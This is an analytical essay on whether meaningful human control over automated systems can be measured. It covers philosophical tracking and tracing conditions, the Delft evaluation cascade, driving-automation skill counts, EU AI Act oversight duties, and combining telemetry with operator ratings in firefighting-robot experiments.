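Disagreement about $w$ goes deeper than disagreement over thresholds, because people who disagree about $w$ may not even agree on which of two cars is under more human control. In a dispute over where to draw the poverty line, both sides still agree on which of two households has less money.

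Settling whose reasons count would still leave the problem of weighing them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a car that should respect traffic law but whose passenger would not mind going slightly over the limit, or ignoring a stop sign that other drivers often overlook. To track reasons, the system has to identify the relevant ones, weigh them and choose an action. Kozlovski argues that the weighing may not show any one option to be best. Of two routes home, one may be quicker and the other quieter, with neither better overall. An assessor can still mark the car down for choosing a route that is worse in every way, but cannot score it by how close it came to the best choice if there was none. Cao adds that a person's reasons may not exist in advance. An artist may find out why she wants blue in a picture only while she is making it,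 and software that predicts blue from her earlier pictures is not responding to that reason.

Another dispute concerns which kind of reason a system should track. A *motivating* reason is what moves a person to act, and a *normative* reason is one that actually counts in favour of an action. If the driver has misread his ticket and his flight leaves tomorrow, he has a motivating reason to hurry but no normative one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Veluwenkamp's argument that meaningful control must concern normative reasons, because a system that only follows what moves its user is not under meaningful control. Pedal pressure and interviews are evidence of what moved the driver, but deciding whether it was a good reason requires a further judgement.

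Veluwenkamp also raises a difficulty for his own reading. Some moral theories hold that everyone has a reason to do whatever makes the world better. The driver, the engineer and a passer-by would then all have the same reason to spare a motorcyclist. A car that brakes for the motorcyclist tracks that reason, but its braking cannot show whose reason it tracked, so it cannot help decide who is responsible for the car's behaviour.

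One can accept most of this argument and still measure control. A passenger seated on a train has a speed of zero relative to the train and perhaps 100 km/h relative to the ground, and both are true values. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats control as always relative to who is in control and at what level. An assessor could report separately that the car followed the lawmakers' limit and that it disregarded the driver's wish to exceed it. The argument does rule out a single score for the car that holds regardless of whose reasons are considered.

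This view would rule out every metric of tracking only if the normative reading were correct and people could never agree on which reasons were good ones. There would then be no settled standard for judging the car's behaviour, even for one named person. That seems too pessimistic for many cases. Reasonable people disagree about John's car, but almost everyone agrees that there is good reason for a car not to drive into a truck.

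### What would have happened otherwise

The tracking condition concerns situations that did not arise as well as the one that did, but a crash record covers only what happened. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss the driver who died in 2016 when his car failed to recognise a truck. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it was responsive to his proximal intentions. An assessor who considered only the brakes would conclude that he had been in control. But he also had a more distal reason, to arrive alive, and the car did not serve it by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane when he was inattentive.

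The usual remedy is to create the missing situations. This may be fairly easy for the car's software, since engineers with the sensor data can often rerun it on the same scene with the truck in a different place. A driver cannot repeat the same drive exactly, but researchers can put comparable drivers in different conditions, as George and colleagues did when they compared several ways of dividing the driving between person and machine. Employers can similarly plant faults for a supervisor to find.

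Suppose the investigator of the motorcycle crash has results from an experiment in which researchers assigned 200 drivers at random to two versions of a simulated car. Of the 100 whose car gave no alarm, 30 avoided the motorcyclist. Of the 100 whose car sounded an alarm two seconds before the danger, 70 avoided him. Leaving chance variation aside, the alarm must prevent a crash for at least 40 drivers in every 100. It could do so for as many as 70, if it also startled into crashing the 30 who would have avoided him without it. Since 70 drivers in 100 crash without an alarm, the chance that it would have saved a driver who crashed without one is between 57% (40 in 70) and 100%, provided that he resembles the drivers in the simulator. A larger experiment of the same kind would not narrow this range to a single figure.

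Experiments can also show whether people are responding to the right thing. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law who wrote about the drone strike for the Modern War Institute, imagines two displays for a weapon's operator, one giving a 95% probability that the target is an enemy and the other emphasising the 5% probability that it is not. If researchers showed each display to half of a group of operators, and the two halves made different decisions about the same target, they would learn that the wording partly controlled those decisions, which nobody could learn from the record of a single strike.

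The argument therefore rules out any metric based only on the record of one event. It does not establish that control has no true value, because a value can exist even if nobody can discover it. However, experiments on behaviour do not measure part of the concept. Suryana concludes that telemetry can capture aspects of tracking during particular events, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone, because tracing depends on what someone understood and which responsibilities they accepted.

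### Control in many hands

In 2018, an automated car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski lists the parties whose responsibility people debated afterwards: the designers, the software engineers, the test driver in the car, the legislators who allowed such cars on public roads, and Uber itself. Each had helped determine what the car could do that night. A perfect recording of the test driver's eyes, hands and feet would not show the decisions the others had made.

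Trabucco makes the same point about weapons. Developers define the limits of a weapon's behaviour, planners then decide whether to use it in a city or on the open sea, and an operator supervises it only after that. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio likewise allow more than one agent to have meaningful control over a system, including a company, a society or a state. They conclude that better automation can increase human control if it makes the car more responsive to the relevant people's reasons, even though the driver then does less. This means control can't be measured just by counting human interventions.

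Collecting records from more people helps, but an assessor cannot simply add their detection rates. Suppose the attendant on a town shuttle and a remote operator each notice half of the shuttle's errors. If they always notice the same ones, together they catch 50%. If their successes are independent, they catch 75%, and if each notices the errors the other misses, they catch all of them. An assessor who has only the two rates cannot tell which case applies, so she needs a record of which errors each person caught.

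A more promising reply is therefore to assess the organisation as a whole. Chin and colleagues hold that groups as well as individuals can be in control. In their example, a delivery company sets goals for cost and punctuality and pursues them through its lorries, managers and drivers, while each driver has the narrower goal of completing a route on time. To be in control, a person or group must be able to set and change goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of the parts must also fit those of the whole. An auditor could look for all of this in a company, but would probably need documents that the company would prefer not to share.

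Tracing may not require a full audit. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the concept to scientific research, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven designed their account for systems with many people behind them, only some of whom need to meet its conditions. The assessor then looks for a suitable person and doesn't have to work out how much control each person has. Even so, a metric based on one operator's data describes only that operator's part in the system, not human control over the whole.

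### The dispute over definitions

All of these replies assume that people can state what they are measuring, but researchers have not agreed on what that is. Article 36's original report named three elements of meaningful human control over weapons. Operators and planners should have adequate information about the target and the effects of the attack, a person should take a positive action to start it, and those responsible should be accountable for the outcome. Trabucco objects to all three. She argues that the laws of armed conflict already require the information, so asking for it adds nothing. Requiring a positive action for every attack gives up the speed that makes an autonomous weapon worth having. Accountability matters, but it comes afterwards and has no effect on what the weapon does. She adds that there is no consensus on the threshold for meaningful human control, and governments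 do not share a term for it. The United States Department of Defense uses "appropriate human judgment" instead.

If she is right, scores for information would mostly measure compliance with existing law. Her objection to accountability is less convincing. People who know they will have to answer for a weapon may well build and use it differently, and under the tracing condition, accountability is part of what makes control meaningful.

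Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the term "meaningful human control" with a "constructive ambiguity" that may help bridge the gap between states with very different positions. The same ambiguity is an obstacle to measurement, and they try to replace it with something more precise. They reject any uniform level of control. Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radar to attack. Germany's MANTIS is a defence system that targets objects. Both can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a count of interventions would be zero for each, but the Harpy has raised serious ethical concerns, especially where civilians may suddenly appear, and MANTIS has not.

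They propose requiring a high level of control over all weapons by default and letting states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. In every case, people must still be able to act as a safeguard against failure, bear accountability and exercise moral agency. This is an argument against one scale for every weapon, but it is compatible with measuring different things for the Harpy and for MANTIS.

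Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing meaningful human control is. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, find no universally accepted definition and regard it as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory people can act on. Chin and colleagues define being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. What counts as reliable depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. Their framework is concerned with whether people can still get what they care about, and does not require anyone to control the AI system itself. By this definition, a driver whose car takes him home on 9,999 evenings out of 10,000 could claim to be in control of getting home, even if he understood nothing about the car's weaknesses. But he could not satisfy the tracing condition, so somebody else would have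 to. Two assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same driver without either making a mistake.

Suryana, who regards meaningful human control as a guiding principle rather than an end-state, is the hardest to place. One of the propositions he had to be ready to defend alongside his dissertation is that nobody will ever hear "This system is fully under meaningful human control". But another calls for ways to quantify human reasons, and the dissertation concludes that meaningful human control is an empirically observable property of the interaction between people and automation. These claims are compatible if "observable" does not imply a maximum or a single number. Similarly, no road junction will ever be completely safe, but engineers can still find out whether fewer people die at a roundabout than at the crossroads it replaced.

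## Grading the conditions for control instead of measuring control

Some researchers propose that experts check whether the conditions that make human control possible are in place, and grade each one. A food inspector does something similar at a new restaurant. It hasn't served anyone yet, so she can't count cases of food poisoning. Instead, she grades the kitchen on whether the fridge is cold, whether the cooks have somewhere to wash their hands and whether anyone knows how to store raw chicken. Grading the conditions for control works even if there is no true amount of control, because nobody claims to be measuring one.

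The most developed version comes from a project on automated driving that engineers, philosophers and psychologists ran at Delft from 2017 to 2021. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) bring its results together in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. They think that ideas such as responsibility will always be partly qualitative, and they look for criteria that come as close to measurement as this allows. They score the tracing condition, which concerns the people who understand a system and answer for it, but not the tracking condition, which concerns the system's responsiveness to people's reasons. They think society should decide which people and which reasons a car should respond to, and that nobody should standardise the answer once and for all.

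### The evaluation cascade

The graders begin by listing everyone who might be in control of the system, such as its driver and its designers. They then judge each of these people on four aspects:

- A: how far operational control is being exerted, meaning direct control of the vehicle's movement
- B: how far a human being is involved
- C: how well that person can understand and use the system
- D: how well that person can understand their own moral responsibility for it

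Each judgement is a score on a six-point scale with a maximum of 5. For each aspect, the graders keep only the highest score that anyone received. They then work down the list, and at each step they carry forward either the new score or the result so far, whichever is lower. If $s_{i,k}$ is the score of person $i$ on aspect $k$, the result after that aspect is

$$c_k = \min\left(c_{k-1},\ \max_i s_{i,k}\right)$$

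The result after D is the grade for the whole system. A low score anywhere limits every result below it, which is why the Delft researchers call the table a cascade.

They describe one application, to a dual-mode vehicle, which either a person or the software can drive. The scores were 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, 2 for understanding the system and 2 for understanding one's responsibility. The result starts at 5, drops to 4 at the second step and to 2 at the third, and stays there, so the vehicle's grade is 2 out of 5. An average of the four scores would have been 3.25, which sounds tolerable despite the low scores for understanding.

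The rule is also better than an average because taking the highest and lowest scores requires only that the graders can put them in order, although they must still be able to compare a 2 for understanding with a 2 for moral awareness. An average is meaningful only if going from 1 to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 4 to 5, and there is no evidence for that. The Delft group gave no rule for combining its four properties of controllable systems, whereas the cascade has one, at least for tracing.

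Under this rule, the grade can hide improvements. If the manufacturer of the dual-mode vehicle made somebody fully aware of their responsibility, raising D from 2 to 5, the grade would remain 2 because C would still limit it. A manufacturer who wants to know what to fix therefore needs all the separate scores. The grade also has no pass mark. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say it is beyond their theory to determine how much control someone needs before it is right to hold them responsible.

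A more serious problem is that the highest scores can come from different people. The engineers of the town shuttle described earlier understand its limits but don't accept responsibility for it, while its attendant accepts responsibility without understanding its limits. Suppose graders give the shuttle 5 for both A and B. They give the engineers 5 for understanding the system and 1 for understanding their responsibility, and the attendant the reverse. The highest score on every aspect is 5, so the shuttle gets the best possible grade. But it fails the tracing condition, which requires one person to have both kinds of understanding.

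Santoni de Sio and colleagues justify taking the highest score by saying that if one person performs an aspect perfectly, control may already be guaranteed. That is reasonable for a single aspect, but not for C and D together. A simple fix is to take the lower of each person's scores for C and D, then use the highest of those results. The engineers and the attendant would each get 1, so the shuttle would too.

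This split between understanding and responsibility also occurs in real crashes. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) judged three American crashes against tracking and tracing: the 2016 collision with a truck in Florida, the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, and a 2018 crash in California in which a Tesla hit a parked police car. Uber's software detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and determined with 1.3 seconds left that the car needed to brake. But emergency braking was disabled, and the car was not designed to warn the driver.

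Calvert and colleagues concluded that nobody satisfied the tracing condition in any of the three cases. The drivers could be expected to know that people might blame them for an accident, but they probably did not understand how badly a person performs after watching a machine for a long time. The manufacturers understood their systems' limits, since they had published warnings about them, but many companies in the industry had used such disclaimers to shield themselves from blame. In the cascade, the manufacturers would do well on C and badly on D, and the drivers would do well on D and badly on C. The unrepaired rule could therefore give these cars a good grade.

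### Counting what a driver must be able to do

To grade C, someone has to decide what a driver needs to understand and be able to do. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) tried to count these requirements in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, using the six levels of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE International. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the person must take over when alerted. At level 4 nobody needs to take over in those conditions, and at level 5 the car can drive anywhere.

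For each level they counted three types of behaviour, using Jens Rasmussen's 1983 classification. *Skill-based* behaviour takes no conscious attention, like steering round a gentle bend. *Rule-based* behaviour follows a rule the person remembers, such as who gives way at a junction. *Knowledge-based* behaviour is working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

Heikoop and colleagues started with a European driver who has just passed the test. They used a list of 128 skills that such a driver should have, drawn up by a working group on driving tests. They took 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and 65 knowledge-based behaviours, such as recognising and handling a skid, from documents about advanced driving courses. They then worked out which of these skills, rules and behaviours each level of automation would take over and which new ones it would add.

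| Behaviours required of the driver | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 114–127 | 114 | 43–114 | 0–40 | 0–39 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 250–255 | 250 | 66–250 | 29–51 | 0–29 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 34–81 | 0 or more | 0 |

The ranges reflect differences between systems and between the conditions in which they work. A person using a level 3 car that drives itself only in traffic jams still needs every skill that level 2 requires, while a person using one that drives itself almost everywhere could need 43 skills, mostly for preparations such as checking the oil.

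The table shows that driving with partial automation (level 2) requires 14 fewer skills than driving an ordinary car but 16 more knowledge-based behaviours. These include coordinating with the automation, understanding who is doing what, and knowing when it is safe to do something else.

Level 3 is worse. If the car takes over as much as that level allows, an ordinary trip uses only 43 of the original 128 skills. But the driver is still the fallback in an emergency and may suddenly need the other 85, which they have had little reason to practise. Heikoop and colleagues call this a mismatch between what the driver must do and what the driver can do, and suggest that designers or control-room operators may be better candidates for responsibility.

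Heikoop and colleagues derived these numbers from training standards, a treaty, course documents and, where the literature had gaps, their own reasoning, without observing any drivers. For level 1, they found eight relevant assistance systems on the market and decided which behaviours each would replace. They marked most of the counts for levels 4 and 5 as uncertain because no consumer car had reached either level at the time. Every behaviour counts equally, so checking the tyre pressure counts as much as merging into traffic. They acknowledge that some behaviours may matter more than others and that nobody had tested the framework empirically.

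So a drop from 128 to 43 means that experts who went through a list thought two-thirds of its items would be taken over by the car, not that a driver has lost two-thirds of their control. This is useful to someone designing a driving course, who can read the list and see what is missing.

Later, 11 Dutch driving examiners described the same problem from experience in a focus group that Santoni de Sio and colleagues recount. They said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that buyers of cars with driver assistance understand the system. They disagreed about the remedy, with some doubting that anyone could learn to supervise a car properly and others preferring learning through experience.

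### Before the crash, and beyond the driver

One advantage of grading is that it can begin before anything goes wrong. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021), in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, give a hypothetical example of a platoon, a line of trucks that follow one another closely and exchange data by radio. Three trucks approach roadworks that block their lane. The leading driver expects his truck to change lanes by itself, begins to doubt that it will, and swerves out at the last moment. The second truck's automation can't copy such a sharp manoeuvre, so it prompts its driver to take over 1.5 seconds before the roadworks. He can't take over in time, and the second and third trucks crash into the roadworks.

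The automation was in operational control until a driver formally took over with 1.5 seconds left. But an assessor could have found the weakness before the trucks set out. In a simulator experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 22 professional truck drivers took an average of two to three seconds to retake control when they had been monitoring the system, and more than five when they had not. They needed more than ten further seconds to become fully engaged in driving. Comparing these times with the warning the truck would give would have shown that its driver was not a working fallback. Calvert and colleagues similarly conclude that, in their example, meaningful human control was already missing before the accident, although this might not have been apparent.

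Their other example concerns blame. The driver leading a platoon of five trucks to a seaport takes an earlier exit than planned, hoping to avoid road closures. Some of the drivers behind him notice in time and steer back onto the planned route. The rest follow him into a suburb, and the operations manager holds every late driver responsible because each could have taken the wheel. The trucks responded to the wheel and pedals, but not to the following drivers' plan to stay on the route, and a driver who wanted to stay on it had very little notice. An assessor who graded the platoon before it set off would have looked at its design as well as who touched the wheel.

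Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, discuss a real example from aviation, the two Boeing Max crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Faulty sensors set off a new automatic control system that the pilots did not know was installed. A grader who had asked those pilots about the system before their first flight would have had to give them the lowest score for understanding it.

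Calvert and colleagues also describe a review of 100 shipping accidents in which Wróbel and colleagues judged what would probably have happened if the ships had been autonomous. They concluded that the ships would have been less likely to run aground, but that a grounding or fire could have had worse consequences because nobody would have been on board to deal with it. The reviewers had to imagine the same accidents without a crew to find this, since counting accidents on existing ships would not have revealed it.

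Grading can also include people whom no recorder in the vehicle would pick up. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) breaks the car and its driver into core components so that manufacturers and licensing authorities can trace control through them. Calvert based his 2025 framework on principles he derived from reviewing how people had applied meaningful human control in defence, driving and healthcare, and from comparing it with related concepts. The framework divides a system into components and subsystems and matches them with the people, organisations and processes that influence them, which it arranges by how close they are to the machine.

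For a surgical robot, for example, an assessor might begin with the surgeon whose hand movements the robot copies, then consider the hospital that trained her, the manufacturer and the authority that approved the robot. If a later model performs some steps by itself, the surgeon does less and the assessor has to pay more attention to the others. Calvert criticises Kwik's framework for autonomous weapons because the operator is the only person in it. Calvert also allows for changes after a system enters service. Drivers learn with practice, and designers or regulators can alter the vehicle or the rules, so a grade given on the first day may soon be out of date.

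### How the law does it

Lawmakers have long specified conditions for control without measuring it. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues note, the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 define control as the possibility for one operator to steer the vehicle directly. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach but with a longer list. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes software for selecting job applicants and for assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to

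- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The first three items correspond roughly to C in the cascade, and the other two concern the authority to act. No item corresponds to D, so an overseer can satisfy all of them without believing that they are responsible for anything. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it sets no score, so somebody has to judge whether the oversight is suitable.

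The only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This helps if both people examine the evidence independently, but not if each assumes the software is right.

High-risk duties such as these were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by European safety legislation. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, or to purely military systems.

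In the debate on autonomous weapons, too, Calvert finds agreement only on basic conditions. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, users should have accurate information, people should be able to intervene in time, and someone should be accountable. He describes how Amoroso and Tamburrini turn such conditions into if-then rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part covers what a person must do. In one situation, a commander might only have to confine the weapon to a certain area, while in another a person has to control every critical event.

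Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in a group of experts under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under the group's 2023 report, states should train operators and, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Drafts from 2025 call for human judgement and control that suit the context. Neither approach produces a score. As of early October 2026, governments are due to decide what to do with the group's work at the convention's next Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November.

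### Who grades, and what a good grade can hide

The grade can depend on who assigns it. Suppose three assessors examine the same car and give it 5 for every aspect except understanding, for which they give 2, 3 and 4. Their final grades are also 2, 3 and 4, because the weakest aspect determines the result of the cascade. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report one set of scores for the dual-mode vehicle and no comparison between graders, so it is unclear whether another panel would also have given it a 2.

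The article on the three crashes shows how difficult these judgements can be even for one team. In the summary table, Calvert and colleagues record a failure of tracking for the drivers, but in the discussion they write that the systems "might in some sense" have satisfied that condition. They also did not know the state of two of the three drivers, so they relied mostly on research on other people to judge what those drivers could appreciate. They inferred the designers' sense of responsibility from company disclaimers. These inferences are sensible, but another panel could draw different ones.

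This would be fairly easy to test. Several panels could grade the same twenty systems independently, and researchers could count how often the grades matched. Frequent mismatches would show that the grades depend heavily on who gives them. If the grades matched closely, that would be encouraging, but they could still be wrong, because people with the same training can make the same mistakes.

Even perfectly reliable graders could pass a system whose supervisors do not supervise. Tom, the loan reviewer, signs whatever the program recommends without opening the file. His bank has trained him well, and he can explain how the program works, where it tends to go wrong and why people trust such programs too much. He has the authority to overturn any recommendation and a button that stops the program, and he knows that he will have to answer for a bad decision. On paper he has every ability that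 Article 14 lists, and the graders give him 5 for everything, the same grade they give Ines, who reads every application in full.

The graders judged Tom's abilities correctly, but they graded only whether he could supervise the program, and in practice he doesn't. To distinguish him from Ines, they would need to observe both on an ordinary working day, for instance how long each keeps a file open, how often each overrides the program, and whether either catches an error the bank has planted.

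## The case for combining telemetry and perception ratings

Suppose the bank's records show that Ines keeps each file open for six minutes and Tom keeps his open for thirty seconds. This is good evidence that Tom isn't supervising the program, but it doesn't explain why. He may be lazy, he may trust the program completely, or his manager may give him 900 files a day. The bank would have to ask him. Asking him without looking at the records would be no better, because Tom can overturn any recommendation and so might honestly reply that he feels in full control.

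The proxy view is that researchers should record what people do, ask them about it, and treat both as evidence of control. Its supporters start from a practical need. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, point out that meaningful human control is increasingly required of new systems, but designers lack metrics for it. A designer choosing between two car alarms needs good grounds, before the car goes on sale, for thinking that one gives the driver more control than the other. She can have those grounds without knowing the true amount of control a driver has with each.

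Each kind of data also covers some of what the other misses. Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, argue that observable behaviour is not enough to evaluate people who supervise machines, because improving a team requires knowing why someone acted as they did. An operator may respond late because she is tired, overloaded or too trusting, and telemetry would show the same delay in each case. Pina and colleagues recommend using at least one metric from each of five classes: mission success, the machine's behaviour, the person's behaviour, the mental and physical states behind it, and how well person and machine work together.

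Finally, agreement between different kinds of data can be stronger evidence than either kind alone. Suppose telemetry and ratings each identify the better of two alarms 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both will pick the better alarm in 49% of comparisons and the worse one in 9%, and they will disagree in the rest. When they agree, they are right in 49 out of 58 cases, or about 84% of the time. This gain depends on the errors being unrelated, which is the weakest point of the argument.

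### Five experts and a firefighting robot

The fire brigade in Rotterdam uses robots to explore burning buildings and put out fires where it is too dangerous to send people. Firefighters mostly steer such robots remotely. Verhagen and colleagues considered a more autonomous robot that would make routine decisions itself and hand the operator any it classified as morally sensitive, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to rescue a victim. The operator could also take back a decision at any time, and would need to when the robot mistook a morally sensitive decision for a routine one.

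Five experts who had published on meaningful human control joined an online discussion about how to measure control over this robot. Two had backgrounds in computer science, and the other three in engineering, law and human factors. For about an hour and a half, they responded to six deliberately provocative statements, for example that a pass mark for tracing would be a good idea.

Verhagen and colleagues chose to quantify the tracing condition, which they call traceability, partly because the evaluation cascade already gave it a score. Most of the experts considered the cascade valuable despite its gaps, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. Another reason was philosophical, as Veluwenkamp, who doubts that tracking can help decide who is responsible, had argued that tracing alone should do so. If he is right, a measure of tracing is arguably all that is needed.

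Most of the experts thought it very difficult to quantify the elements of meaningful human control accurately, and two pointed out that one can make a concept usable in practice without quantifying it. The experts preferred aiming for the highest possible score over setting a pass mark, and they wanted to see the separate scores as well as the final one.

The resulting method keeps the four aspects of the cascade but adds evidence from a simulated fire to the graders' judgements.

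| Aspect of the cascade | Tests and records | Judgements and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | None | A score based on the design, and the operator's rating of experienced control |
| Human involvement | Questions about the fire during pauses | A score based on the design |
| Understanding and using the robot | Questions about the robot during pauses, and a record of interventions | None |
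| Understanding one's responsibility | Share of outcomes that follow firefighting guidelines | An interview afterwards |

The questions during pauses come from an established technique for measuring situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. The researchers stop the simulation at random moments and ask the operator, for instance, where the fire started. The operator's score is the percentage of correct answers.

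The record of interventions gives two rates. If the robot wrongly keeps 20 morally sensitive decisions for itself and the operator takes back 15 of them, her *hit rate* is 75%. If she also takes back 10 routine decisions, only 15 of her 25 interventions are necessary, so her *true discovery rate* is 60%. Two of the experts thought that only the hit rate mattered for meaningful human control, since an unnecessary intervention still keeps a person in charge. But an operator who took back every decision would have a hit rate of 100% without judging any of them, which is a good reason to record both rates.

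Verhagen and colleagues set out to develop a purely quantitative method, but added interviews because the experts considered outcomes indirect evidence at best. A person who is fully in control can make a mistake, and a single good result may be misleading. All five experts agreed that a miss caused by overload indicates a lack of meaningful human control, and that when an operator fails to notice a moral problem, one has to know why.

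Verhagen and colleagues give the example of an overloaded operator and an inexperienced one, whose results after each step of the cascade are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 3, 3, 2, 2, respectively. The overloaded operator has the lower final grade but may be easier to help, because only her ability to interact with the robot is poor, and having the robot send fewer messages might fix that. The inexperienced operator has three weak aspects and needs training. An interviewer could find out about this difference by asking each operator about the decisions they missed.

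This was one discussion among five people, and a single researcher coded the transcript. Verhagen and colleagues defend both choices as suited to a specialised subject. Their proposal for what to measure is well reasoned, but experts' approval doesn't show that the measures work.

### The method in use

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) later used the method in an experiment with 72 participants, mostly young adults from the researchers' university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised two robots in simulated office fires lasting up to 15 minutes. The robots predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. One handed over every decision above 3.5 and the other only those above 5, so the first gave participants 71% of the decisions and the second gave them 19%.

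The researchers converted five measures to a scale from 0 to 1: experienced control, awareness of the fire, understanding of the robot, correctness of interventions, and sense of moral responsibility. A participant's score for meaningful human control was the lowest of the five. The average was 50.58% with the less autonomous robot and 46.90% with the more autonomous one. This difference was statistically significant but small relative to the standard deviation, which was more than 10 percentage points for each robot. Understanding of the robot was most often the lowest measure, in 39% of cases.

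A score of 47% does not mean that participants had nearly half of all possible control. Taking the lowest of several imperfect measurements makes the result too low. Suppose someone's true score is 0.7 on all five measures, but each measurement is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Her final score will be 0.6 unless all five errors are upward, which has a 1 in 32 chance. On the scale for understanding, even a participant who guessed every time would get 25% on average, because each question had four possible answers.

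The rules for scoring interventions may also have contributed to the difference between the robots. A participant who never changed who made a decision would get a perfect intervention score with the less autonomous robot, because that robot already handed over every decision it was supposed to, but would lose points with the more autonomous one. This is reasonable for comparing two designs, since a good design should require fewer interventions, but a perfect score is not evidence that the participant was supervising the robot.

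The experiment provides better support for combining the two kinds of data. Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the robots, although one gave them almost four times the share of decisions that the other did. Researchers relying on what participants noticed would have missed a large difference in the record. The record also showed that participants took back only 27% of the decisions that, by the study's standard, the more autonomous robot should have handed over. It could not show why they left the rest alone. In interviews with 22 of the participants, the main reasons for not intervening were that they trusted the robot and thought it competent, predictable and ethical.

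Participants took back more decisions when the robot's messages described the possible consequences of each option, but their final scores for meaningful human control did not differ detectably from those of participants who received other explanations. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft, brings together the method and this application of it.

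### Thirty-four indicators for one car

*Assessment of the cooperation between driver and vehicle automation* (2023) identifies 34 indicators, in seven dimensions, of how well a driver and a car's automation work together. The methods for measuring them fall into four categories: subjective methods such as questionnaires, behavioural ones such as reaction times and steering responses, neurophysiological ones such as heart rate and pupil size, and heuristic evaluation, in which assessors usually check a design against accepted principles.

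The list helps a car maker notice what it has forgotten to measure. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much each indicator contributes or how the indicators are related, so the car maker can't yet use the list to calculate an overall score. Suppose two cars each pass on 33 of the 34 indicators. One fails because drivers find a display slightly hard to read, and the other because drivers can't tell whether they or the car are steering. Both would score 97% if every indicator counted equally, though the second failure is much more serious. Overlap between indicators would also distort the score. If five indicators all get worse when a driver is sleepy, adding them up counts sleepiness five times.

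The researchers also say that work is still needed to define when each requirement is met and to establish how validly and reliably each method measures its indicator. Weights would be of little use without that evidence, because a car maker could weight an indicator correctly but use a method that measures something else.

### How to check a proxy without ground truth

Psychologists have faced the same problem, because they cannot compare the results of an anxiety questionnaire with a known amount of anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out how to validate a test when no accepted standard exists. The researcher states what the quality should be related to, then checks whether the test results show those relations. Scores for exam anxiety, for example, should be higher outside an exam hall than on a beach. No single result proves that the test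 is valid, but each successful prediction makes it more credible, and a failure means that something is wrong with the test or the theory.

Pina and colleagues include construct validity among their criteria for choosing metrics. Four tests of it are useful for proxies for control.

The questions during pauses are a proxy for how well an operator understands the robot. One of the five experts suggested another proxy, which is to describe a situation, ask the operator what the robot will do, and then run the simulation to check her answer. If both measure understanding, operators who do well on one test should also do well on the other. They might not, because some of the questions in the 2025 experiment were about which victim the robot had found in a particular office, and a participant with a good memory could answer these without knowing how the robot made decisions.

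Two measures can also disagree without either being wrong. In another experiment in Verhagen's dissertation, a robot gave people bad advice during a simulated rescue. Whether people and the robot carried out tasks jointly affected how rated trust fell and recovered, but had no detectable effect on how appropriately people relied on the robot's advice. The two measures captured different moments, because participants had to decide whether to follow the advice before they knew if it was correct, and rated their trust afterwards.

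This test is in tension with the advice to avoid redundant metrics. Pina and colleagues found that their laboratory had often collected too many correlated metrics, which they considered wasteful. That criticism is fair for a finished set of instruments, but researchers who are still validating a proxy need a second measure of the same thing to compare it with. They can drop the more expensive one later.

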